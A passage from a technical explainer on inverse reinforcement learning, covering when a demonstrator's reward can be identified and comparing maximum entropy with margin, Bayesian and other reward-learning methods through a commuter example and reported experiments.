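The theorem of Cao and colleagues covers finite numbers of states and actions. In 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended it to very general spaces, such as the continuous joint angles of a robot arm, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They prove that two rewards give the same distribution over trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping, ignoring differences in situations that have probability zero. For instance, changing the reward at one exact joint angle has no effect if the arm has zero probability of stopping there. The result assumes that the demonstrator follows soft value iteration, and it does not single out one reward.

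When outcomes are random, shaping uses the average potential of the possible next states. Two rewards can then be equivalent even if they give different totals on individual trips, as long as the expected difference between the totals is the same whatever the driver does.

In the version of the railway example where the barrier causes only a short wait on half of mornings, two different rewards can make the same predictions. One penalises each turn by 1.099. The other does the same but also adds 1 for taking B and subtracts 2 for each wait. The expected addition for choosing B is 1 − ½ × 2 = 0, so both rewards predict that the driver takes B on 19% of trips. The predictions match only because the chance of a wait is one half. If the railway closes and the barrier stays up, the first prediction remains 19% and the second rises to 39%.

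### Strength of preference and noise

Cao and colleagues assume that the noise level λ is known, and we set it to 1 in the earlier examples. If we double λ and every reward, every Q and V also doubles and the policy stays the same. Our driver's fitted weight of −1.099 is therefore the true weight divided by λ. The driver could have a true weight of −1.099 and a noise level of 1, or a true weight of −10.99 and a noise level of 10.

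Gleave and Toyer note that a larger reward makes the policy less random under the maximum causal entropy model. Fitting the model can therefore give a reward weight a definite size, but that size only measures how strong the preference is relative to the noise.

The mixture matters when something changes the noise. Suppose our driver's detours are mistakes and a navigation app halves λ. The weight in the exponential formula becomes −2.197, and the average falls from 0.5 turns per trip to 0.2. An analyst who fitted the model to the new trips and ignored the app would conclude that the driver now dislikes turns twice as much. The same problem affects comparisons between two drivers, since one may simply be more erratic than the other.

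The ratio between two weights is safer to interpret than either weight alone, because λ divides both and cancels out. If the fitted weight on a minute of driving were −0.2, a turn with a fitted weight of −1.1 would be as bad as 5.5 minutes of driving at any noise level.

The source of the noise also matters. Kang proves that the entropy bonus and the economists' hidden random terms lead to the same policy, but they can imply opposite conclusions about whether a change is good for the driver. Suppose the city closes route D, and the driver divides its trips among A, B and C in the usual proportions. If the driver takes D for hidden reasons, the closure does harm, because the average value of a trip falls from log(16/9) to log(15/9), a loss of 0.065. If trips on D are mistakes and only turns matter, the closure helps, because the average return rises from −0.549 to −0.439.

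### Watching the driver somewhere else

Better evidence comes from behaviour in a second environment. After the change at the first junction, the odds of turning there are exp(v)/3. If the driver turns there on 31% of trips, v must be about 0.288, which rules out the other rewards in the table. Even if we knew the old behaviour exactly, an estimate of v from 100 trips would have a standard error of about 0.22. The value of the first junction is still undetermined, but every trip starts there, so it adds the same amount to every trip.

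Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose two agents have the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each agent's policy gives a formula for the reward, and each formula contains its own unknown values. Equating the two formulas gives one linear equation for each state and action. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant.

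*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for "differ enough" that a computer can check. With n states there are 2n unknown values, n for each agent. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix of the equations has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. A version of this condition for rewards that are linear in given features is easier to satisfy when there are few features.

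A second discount factor alone is sometimes enough. A patient agent gives more weight to later rewards than an impatient one does, so comparing their behaviour can separate immediate rewards from later ones. But the comparison would not reveal the bonus per segment in our driver's old town, because every route there has four segments and the bonus adds the same amount to all of them at any discount factor.

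A deadline can also help identify the reward, even with only one agent. On the last step, the only later reward is a final one, which the analyst must know, so the agent's choice reflects the immediate reward. Earlier choices also reflect future rewards. If the reward function doesn't change over time, Cao and colleagues show that comparing choices at different times can identify it up to a constant. The agent must be able to reach every state and sufficiently vary the time it spends in each. A commuter who never passes the same place twice on a trip doesn't provide this variation.

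Some parts of a reward function remain hidden however many agents we watch. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, one that develops independently of the agent's actions and of everything else. For example, a driver may greatly prefer sunny mornings to wet ones, but their choice of route doesn't affect the weather, so it can't reveal that preference. Not knowing the preference does little harm to predictions as long as the driver can't control the weather.

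The leftover constant can change predictions if the process ends. In the model of Cao and colleagues, the process never ends, so the agent collects the constant at every step, whatever it does. But a trip to work ends on arrival. If the constant also stops there, it is the same as the bonus per segment that reversed the prediction in the new town. To avoid this, the modeller has to treat "at work" as a state where the agent keeps collecting the constant, or fix the reward in that state at zero.

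These results assume that the agents share one reward, choose with the same known noise level, and act in environments with known transition probabilities. Rolland and colleagues warn that slight inaccuracies in the estimated transition probabilities can change the rank of the matrix, so a reward may appear identifiable when it isn't. They also give a condition under which any reward that fits two agents will produce an optimal policy in a third environment. If that condition holds, a road planner who only wants to predict behaviour after a particular closure doesn't need to identify the true reward.

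### Settling the reward by assumption

Without a second environment, we can still get a unique answer by restricting the rewards we consider. One restriction is that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action. Gleave and Toyer show that when outcomes are certain, a single policy then determines the reward up to a constant if all the states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one move from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. If a robot on a chequered floor must move to a neighbouring square each time, the squares are not all linked, because every move from a white square leads to a black one and vice versa. Allowing the robot to stay where it is links them all. The restriction is unnatural for our driver because turning is an action, so the state would have to record which road the driver came from.

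Economists often fix part of the reward in advance. Kang credits the classic identification result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and calls its condition the anchor-action assumption. The analyst assumes that the reward of one action is known in every state, often as zero, and that the discount factor and the distribution of the hidden terms are known too. With these rewards known, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives one equation for each unknown value, and these equations have a single solution.

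If we set the reward for going straight to zero at both junctions, we get values of 0.575 and 0.288 and a penalty of 1.099 per turn, as in the first row of the table. But suppose the second junction is next to a busy school, and passing it lowers the driver's reward by 2 whichever way the driver goes. Every route on the old roads passes the school, so the driver's behaviour there doesn't change, and neither does the anchored reward. After the city rebuilds the road, the anchored model predicts that the driver will turn at the first junction on 31% of trips. The driver would actually turn there on about 6%, to avoid the school. The anchor does no harm when we describe the old trips, but we need separate evidence for it to predict the effect of a change.

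Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to choose among the rewards that fit the policy without knowing any reward in advance. They take the reward with the smallest average square, weighting each state and action by how often the expert visits it. Exactly one reward achieves this minimum. Their method first estimates the policy and then calculates the reward from it, and they prove that the second step adds little to the statistical error of the first.

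Their model is discounted and runs forever, but we can apply the same criterion to our driver's two junctions. It gives 0.275 for going straight and −0.824 for turning at each, and predicts turns at the first junction on 37% of trips after the change. The gap between the two rewards is 1.099, as in the other solutions, but the criterion shifts both so that they average zero at each junction. It does so because that makes the squares small, and we have no evidence that the driver's actual rewards average zero.

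The result also depends on where we observe the driver. For a driver whose true reward is the first row of the table, the least-squares penalty for turning instead of going straight at the first junction is 1.099 in the old layout and 0.811 in the rebuilt one, even though the driver's preferences haven't changed. Belomestny and colleagues describe their choice as a representative of the rewards that fit, rather than a way of removing the ambiguity. It gives statisticians a well-defined quantity to estimate, but it is no more likely than the other rewards that fit to be the driver's own.

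### If people choose in some other way

All of these results also assume that people's choices are noisy in the way the model specifies. If the reward is unrestricted, behaviour in one environment cannot test this assumption. Cao and colleagues proved that every policy that gives each action some probability, including one full of mistakes, is optimal for some reward. Suppose a newcomer dislikes turning but keeps missing junctions and averages 1.2 turns per trip. Fitting our model would give turning a weight of +0.405, wrongly implying that the newcomer enjoys it.

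A short list of features makes the assumption easier to test. Suppose a driver deliberately takes A on half of all trips, but is distracted on the other half and picks one of the four routes at random. The driver then takes A on 62.5% of trips and B, C and D on 12.5% each, for an average of 0.5 turns. The fitted weight is again −1.099, but the driver's true weight could be any negative number, because the strength of the preference doesn't affect this behaviour.

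The two kinds of driver react differently to new options. When the choice is between a route with no turns and one with three, the exponential model predicts that a driver will take the three-turn route on 1 trip in 28, while the distracted driver would take it on 1 trip in 4.

If we have the full log of routes, we can detect the difference. The fitted model's log loss is 0.051 nats per trip higher than that of the driver's actual rule, so after 100 trips the data would typically be more than a hundred times as likely under that rule as under the fitted model. But if we then added a feature for each route, the exponential model would fit the log perfectly and assign D exactly the same reward as B.

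More data of the same kind would not help. More trips shrink one part of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's error bound, but not the part that reflects the distance between the demonstrator and the best-fitting model. For the distracted driver, this distance is the 0.051 nats. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest that imitating the policy directly is preferable when the policy is simple but no reward in the model produces it, as in this case.

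There are reasons to expect such failures with real people. Rolland and colleagues report that empirical and experimental work in economics often rejects simple reward functions and finds systematic biases in how people choose. They also mention a proof that some tasks cannot be expressed as maximising a reward, and say that IRL researchers, themselves included, set this difficulty aside by assuming that the expert has a reward function.

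A second environment helps here too, because a single reward may fail to explain the choices in both. The rebuilt layout is unchanged from the second junction onward. If the driver used to turn there on 25% of visits and now turns on 40%, no fixed reward with a fixed noise level fits both figures. The mismatch would show that something in the model is wrong, but not whether the driver's preferences changed, the noise changed, or the driver never chose in the assumed way.

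## How does it compare with other ways of breaking the tie?

Maximum entropy is one of several rules for learning a reward from behaviour that many rewards could explain. Ng and Russell proposed another in 2000, and Bayesian methods keep many rewards as candidates instead of picking one. All of these methods add assumptions to the evidence, and those assumptions matter most when the demonstrator is imperfect or there are few demonstrations.

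### The largest margin

Ng and Russell's rule selects the reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This excludes the zero reward, under which all behaviours score the same. In 2006 Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich refined the idea into maximum margin planning, which requires a larger margin over alternatives that differ more from the demonstrations.

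In the layout with two junctions in a row, we can set the required margin between two routes to the number of junctions at which they differ. For a driver who uses route A every day, A must then beat B and C by at least 1 and D by at least 2. With a weight of θ on turns, A beats B and C by −θ and D by −2θ, so any weight of −1 or below works. The method picks the one closest to zero, −1, whereas maximum entropy had no finite weight for this driver. The number means little, because, as *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes, the size of the margin is arbitrary. Margins ten times as large would give a weight of −10.

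The driver who averages 0.5 turns is harder, since no weight makes every observed trip beat its alternatives. The method then allows violations and keeps their total as small as it can. Chen, Monfort and colleagues, in *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer* (2016), call the penalty the structured hinge loss. For an observed route τᵢ it is

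max over τ of [θ·f(τ) + ℓ(τ, τᵢ)] − θ·f(τᵢ),

where ℓ is the required margin. The log loss that maximum entropy minimises has the logarithm of a sum over all routes in place of this maximum.

For weights between −1 and 1, each junction where the driver went straight adds 1 + θ to the penalty, and each junction where the driver turned adds 1 − θ. Our driver goes straight three times in four, so the average is

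¾(1 + θ) + ¼(1 − θ) = 1 + θ/2,

which falls as θ falls to −1. Below −1 the first term stays at zero while the second keeps growing, so the best weight is −1 again. The same is true of anyone who turns at fewer than half the junctions. A driver who averages 0.1 turns per trip and one who averages 0.9 both get a weight of −1, and the method predicts route A every day for both. It finds which way the preference points but not how strong it is.

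In return, the method needs only a planner that can find the best route, not a partition function. A near-copy of route B doesn't change the maximum if we require no margin between the copies. The new edition of the map, which moved the maximum entropy weight to −1.333, would therefore leave this method's weight at −1.

Chen and colleagues point out a more serious fault. The method can miss the best prediction even with unlimited data and a very flexible reward. Suppose a commuter uses three unrelated routes on 40%, 30% and 30% of days, the reward can give each route its own return, and the margin between any two routes is 1. Guessing the first route every day would be wrong least often. But the average hinge loss is 1 when all three returns are equal, and raising the first route's return by a small amount t increases the loss to 1 + 0.2t, so the method leaves the returns equal.

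*Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends margin methods when one reward is clearly better than the alternatives, which fits the driver who never turns. Ng and Russell's margin algorithm also favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir showed in 2007 that the algorithm finds the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, which is the prior behind the l1 penalty.

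### Keeping a spread of rewards

Ramachandran and Amir's own method, Bayesian IRL, returns a probability distribution over rewards, called the posterior. To compute it, the modeller multiplies each reward's prior probability by the probability of the demonstrations under that reward, then rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose we give the weight on turns a Gaussian prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and observe eight turns in 16 trips. The posterior peaks at about −0.95, the same value we found when we used this prior to estimate a single weight, but now we also keep the posterior's standard deviation of about 0.37. If the driver had made no turns in 16 trips, the peak would be at about −2.5 instead of diverging to minus infinity.

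The posterior is most useful where the data contain no information, as with the bonus per segment in the old town. A maximum entropy program that leaves this bonus at zero predicts that the driver will take the short route in the new town 75% of the time. A Bayesian who gives the bonus the same Gaussian prior as before still has that prior after seeing the trips. With the weight on turns held at −1.099, the Bayesian assigns a 39% chance that the driver's reward favours the long route, and the average predicted probability of the short route drops to about 60%.

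That 60% comes from the prior, though, and would be 74% with a prior standard deviation of 0.1. Bayesian IRL shows how much of an answer depends on assumptions made before the first trip, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity that limits reward recovery.

The main obstacle has been computing time, because a posterior requires evaluating a great many candidate rewards, and each evaluation means solving a planning problem. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work by learning a distribution over the values of actions. Rewards can then be calculated from these values in one step, since the reward of an action is its value minus the discounted value of what follows.

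They tested the method on 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five demonstrations of five steps on each. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90.1% of squares, compared with 52.1% for AVRIL, an earlier fast method. Policies based on the average reward in the posterior scored 70.8 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 100. A slow sampling method that approximates the posterior more closely scored 75.4. But the simulated experts chose actions exactly as the method assumes, so the intervals may be too narrow when the demonstrations come from people.

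### Choosing one action at a time

Bayesian IRL also usually uses a different model of choice. It gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the return from taking the action and then behaving optimally, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. Maximum causal entropy assigns probabilities action by action too, but it uses soft values, which count all the ways to continue, not just the best one.

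The 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues illustrates the difference with three equally good routes, two of which share their first street. The action model sends half the drivers down each first street, because the best route from one is as good as the best route from the other. Drivers on the shared street then split evenly again, so the three routes get 50%, 25% and 25%. In the maximum entropy model, the shared street has twice the total weight because two routes continue from it, so each route gets one third of the drivers.

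Researchers call this effect "label bias". The action model compares a route only with the alternatives at each junction along it, so routes through parts of the network with many branches lose probability at every branch. If the two routes in the example reach the destination by different streets, drivers going home face three exits at once and the action model gives each route one third, so the same preferences lead to different shares in the two directions.

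Label bias can make a worse route the most probable. If the separate route's return is 0.3 lower than the other two routes' and β is 1, the action model gives it 43% of trips and each of the others 29%. The maximum entropy model gives it 27% and each of the others 36%.

In our driver's layout with two junctions in a row, the models agree because turning and going straight lead to the same next junction. They disagree in the layout where the first junction has separate exits for A and B and a third exit that leads on to C and D. With a weight of −1.099, the action model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. B is more likely than C only because the driver on C passes another junction.

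Whether this is a fault depends on how people choose. If the two routes that share a street are nearly the same, people's actual choices may be closer to 50%, 25% and 25% than to three equal shares, for the reasons behind the route overlap corrections. In Bobu and colleagues' experiment with one path on the left and three similar ones on the right, a model that chose a side first would have come much closer to the real shares than the trajectory model did.

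The action model may also suit drivers who plan well but sometimes take a wrong turn, and who don't allow for future mistakes when they plan. These drivers gain nothing from an extra street that they would only enter by mistake. Soft values describe a driver who gains something from having more ways to continue, perhaps because one of them may turn out to be convenient that day.

### The taxi drivers of Pittsburgh

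In the same 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues compared the rules on real trips. They collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and about 13,000 trips. After discarding unsuitable trips, they trained the models on a fifth of the rest and tested them on the other 7,403. Each model predicted the route of a test trip from its start and end.

The table shows the average share of distance that the predicted and real routes had in common, the share of trips with at least 90% overlap, and the average log probability of the real route. The second action model uses the weights learned by the first but predicts the route with the lowest total cost instead of the most probable one.

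| Method | Average overlap | Trips with at least 90% overlap | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action model | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action model, lowest cost | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the improvements were statistically significant at the 1% level. But the gaps are small. Its lead over the better action model is about one percentage point of overlap and about 165 more close matches out of 7,403 trips. The trips also came from only 25 drivers and are not independent, so a test that treated them as independent would overstate how confident we should be in a gap of this size.

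When the action model predicts the highest-reward route instead of the most probable one, its overlap rises by 0.44 points, which is the loss caused directly by label bias in choosing a route. The remaining 1.05 points of maximum entropy's lead come from better weights. Replacing travel time with learned weights of any kind gained more, between 2.9 and 6.4 points.

The log probabilities differ more. A gap of 1.06 means that maximum entropy typically gave the real route almost three times the probability that the action model did. We would expect it to do well on this measure, since its training minimises log loss. Maximum margin has no score here because it doesn't produce probabilities.

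The factor of three is weak evidence. Ziebart and colleagues restricted the maximum entropy model to a fixed set of reasonably good paths, and they do not say whether the action model had the same restriction. A model that spreads its probability over fewer paths can give each of them more. They also describe the scored paths as training paths in the text but as withheld paths in a caption.

The study measures how well the method predicts drivers' routes, because nobody knew the drivers' true rewards. Later accounts sometimes overstate the result. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that the method correctly predicted nearly 80% of paths, but that figure is the average overlap between predicted and actual routes. The method predicted nearly the whole route on 53% of trips.

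### An imperfect helicopter pilot

In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum margin planning and maximum causal entropy on poor demonstrations. They added noise to the actions of a controller that was optimal for hovering a simulated helicopter, then recorded five flights of 100 time steps each. Each method learned a cost function from these flights. The researchers then built the optimal controller for each learned cost function and scored that controller by the true cost function.

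The margin method's controller performed poorly. Ziebart and colleagues explain that no cost function has an optimal trajectory with the features of the noisy demonstration flights, so the reward the method was searching for did not exist. The maximum entropy controller did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better.

Apart from errors in estimating the feature averages, the learned controller could not have done worse than the pilot. The true cost is quadratic in the helicopter's state and actions, and the features were the averages of their squares and products. A policy that matches them has the same expected cost as the pilot, by the argument that Abbeel and Ng used for linear rewards. In this kind of system, the maximum entropy policy takes the actions of the optimal controller for the learned cost and adds random noise that is independent of the state. Removing the noise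 leaves the learned controller and can only lower a quadratic cost.

The experiment measures how well the resulting controller performs. It is a good fit for maximum entropy because the pilot's errors were random noise around an optimal plan. If the pilot had a consistent bad habit, the guarantee would still hold as long as the averages matched, but the controller might copy the habit.

### Other entropies and other losses

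Maximum entropy gives every available action some probability, so the probabilities of poor actions can add up when there are many of them. Suppose one action is good and 99 others have values 3 lower. The exponential formula gives the good action a probability of only 17%.

In 2018, Lee, Choi and Oh, in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, replaced Shannon's measure with a version of Tsallis entropy, the average of ½(1 − π(a | s)) added up over time. For a single choice, maximising it means minimising Σp², the rule that gave route D no probability. The policy becomes

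π(a | s) = max(Q(s, a)/α − τ(s), 0),

where α is the strength of the entropy bonus and the threshold τ(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Actions whose values fall below the threshold get a probability of exactly zero. With α = 1, the good action in the example is chosen every time.

At each of our driver's two junctions, the probability of turning is now (1 + θ)/2 for weights between −1 and 1, so an average of 0.5 turns gives a weight of −0.5. The routes have the same probabilities as under Shannon entropy, including 1/16 for D, because we now apply the rule to each junction rather than to whole routes. For the driver who never turns, a weight of −1 fits exactly, whereas no finite weight did under the exponential model. But every weight below −1 fits equally well, so the old ambiguity about a perfect demonstrator returns.

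Lee and colleagues prove that their policy has the lowest worst-case squared error, just as the Shannon version has the lowest worst-case log loss. They then tested imitation in two settings. In the first, an agent could head for any of four goals, and the 300 demonstrations covered all four. Methods based on Shannon entropy earned rewards similar to the new method's but tended to reach fewer goals. However, the expert's policy came from a Tsallis method, which gave the new method an advantage.

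The second setting had four simulated bodies to control, with 4 to 25 demonstrations. The Tsallis method achieved the highest returns on three of the four as demonstrations increased, and about the same as a Shannon version on the fourth. Part of its advantage may be that its entropy could be calculated exactly for the type of policy used, while the Shannon version had to approximate its own.

Chen and colleagues let the modeller choose the loss. They set up a game in which the learner picks a policy to make the loss small, and an adversary picks demonstrator behaviour that makes it large while still matching the demonstrated averages. With log loss, this is the minimax argument for maximum entropy, but the learner's best policy can be quite different under other losses.

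For example, suppose we lose 1 whenever we guess the driver's route wrongly. The driver takes route A on at least half the trips under every distribution that averages 0.5 turns, so guessing A every day is right at least half the time. No other strategy guarantees this, because the driver might split trips evenly between A and B, or between A and C. We don't need the probabilities 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16 to choose this strategy.

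The game also covers a learner with a different body from the demonstrator's, such as a robot that has to go around obstacles a person can step over. In simulated grid navigation, with 100 trajectories for training and 100 for testing, the adversarial method stayed closer to the demonstrator than maximum margin planning did in every setting. In a second test, the methods learned to pan a camera from 23 recordings of a human operator filming high-school basketball and were scored on another 23. The adversarial method again did better, and the margin methods did much worse than simple regression. Both tests measure imitation, and neither included maximum entropy, so they don't show how much replacing log loss helps.

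### Tests from 2026

Bajgar and colleagues also compared their Bayesian method with IQ-Learn, which fits a single set of the soft action values that maximum causal entropy uses. Both methods learned two Atari games from screen images and 20 demonstrations.

| Measure | Bayesian method | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, average score | 19.7 | 20.0 |
| Space Invaders, average score | 701 | 740 |
| Pong, log-likelihood of new expert actions | −2.09 | −12.43 |
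| Space Invaders, log-likelihood of new expert actions | −5.19 | −8.99 |

The Bayesian method was clearly better at prediction, as measured by log-likelihood. It averages over many plausible values, so it rarely gives an action a tiny probability, while relying on a single estimate can mean giving a high probability to the wrong action. The differences in game scores, which measure imitation, are within the margin of error. In two smaller environments, a lunar lander and a simulated highway, the Bayesian method needed fewer demonstrations to reach the expert's level, but the other methods caught up as the data increased.

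A Bayesian approach can also handle demonstrations from several people. If half our trips came from a driver who averages 0.2 turns and half from one who averages 0.8, the overall average would still be 0.5. Maximum entropy would return a single weight of −1.099, although the drivers' separate weights are −2.197 and −0.405. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) tested a method for working out how many types of demonstrator there are. They simulated 20 trajectories on a grid of 100 squares, ten from an expert drawn to red objects and ten from one drawn to blue.

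The Bayesian method sorted all 20 trajectories correctly. Maximum entropy scored zero on this measure, but only because it fits a single reward and so puts everyone in one group. On reward recovery, the Bayesian method had an average error of 1.355 and maximum entropy 1.194. These figures aren't directly comparable, since one covers both experts and the other only the nearest. Both errors are large, given that the researchers scaled all weight vectors to length 1 and two such vectors at right angles are 1.414 apart. The test therefore shows that the Bayesian method can tell demonstrators apart, but not that it recovers their rewards.

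Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the maximum entropy rule but changed the form of the reward. Their reward depends on the distance between a state's features and a learned point, measured in a curved space. On simulated grids, plans made with this reward scored better under the true reward than plans made with a learned linear reward or a neural network, including on new grids with the objects moved. The curved reward also predicted the paths of visitors to a ceramics gallery in Los Angeles more closely, using 15 parameters to the neural network's 1,601, though this result is tentative because the gallery data included only four test trajectories. None of these three papers compares margin, Bayesian and maximum entropy methods on the same demonstrations, so the taxi study remains the closest to a direct comparison.
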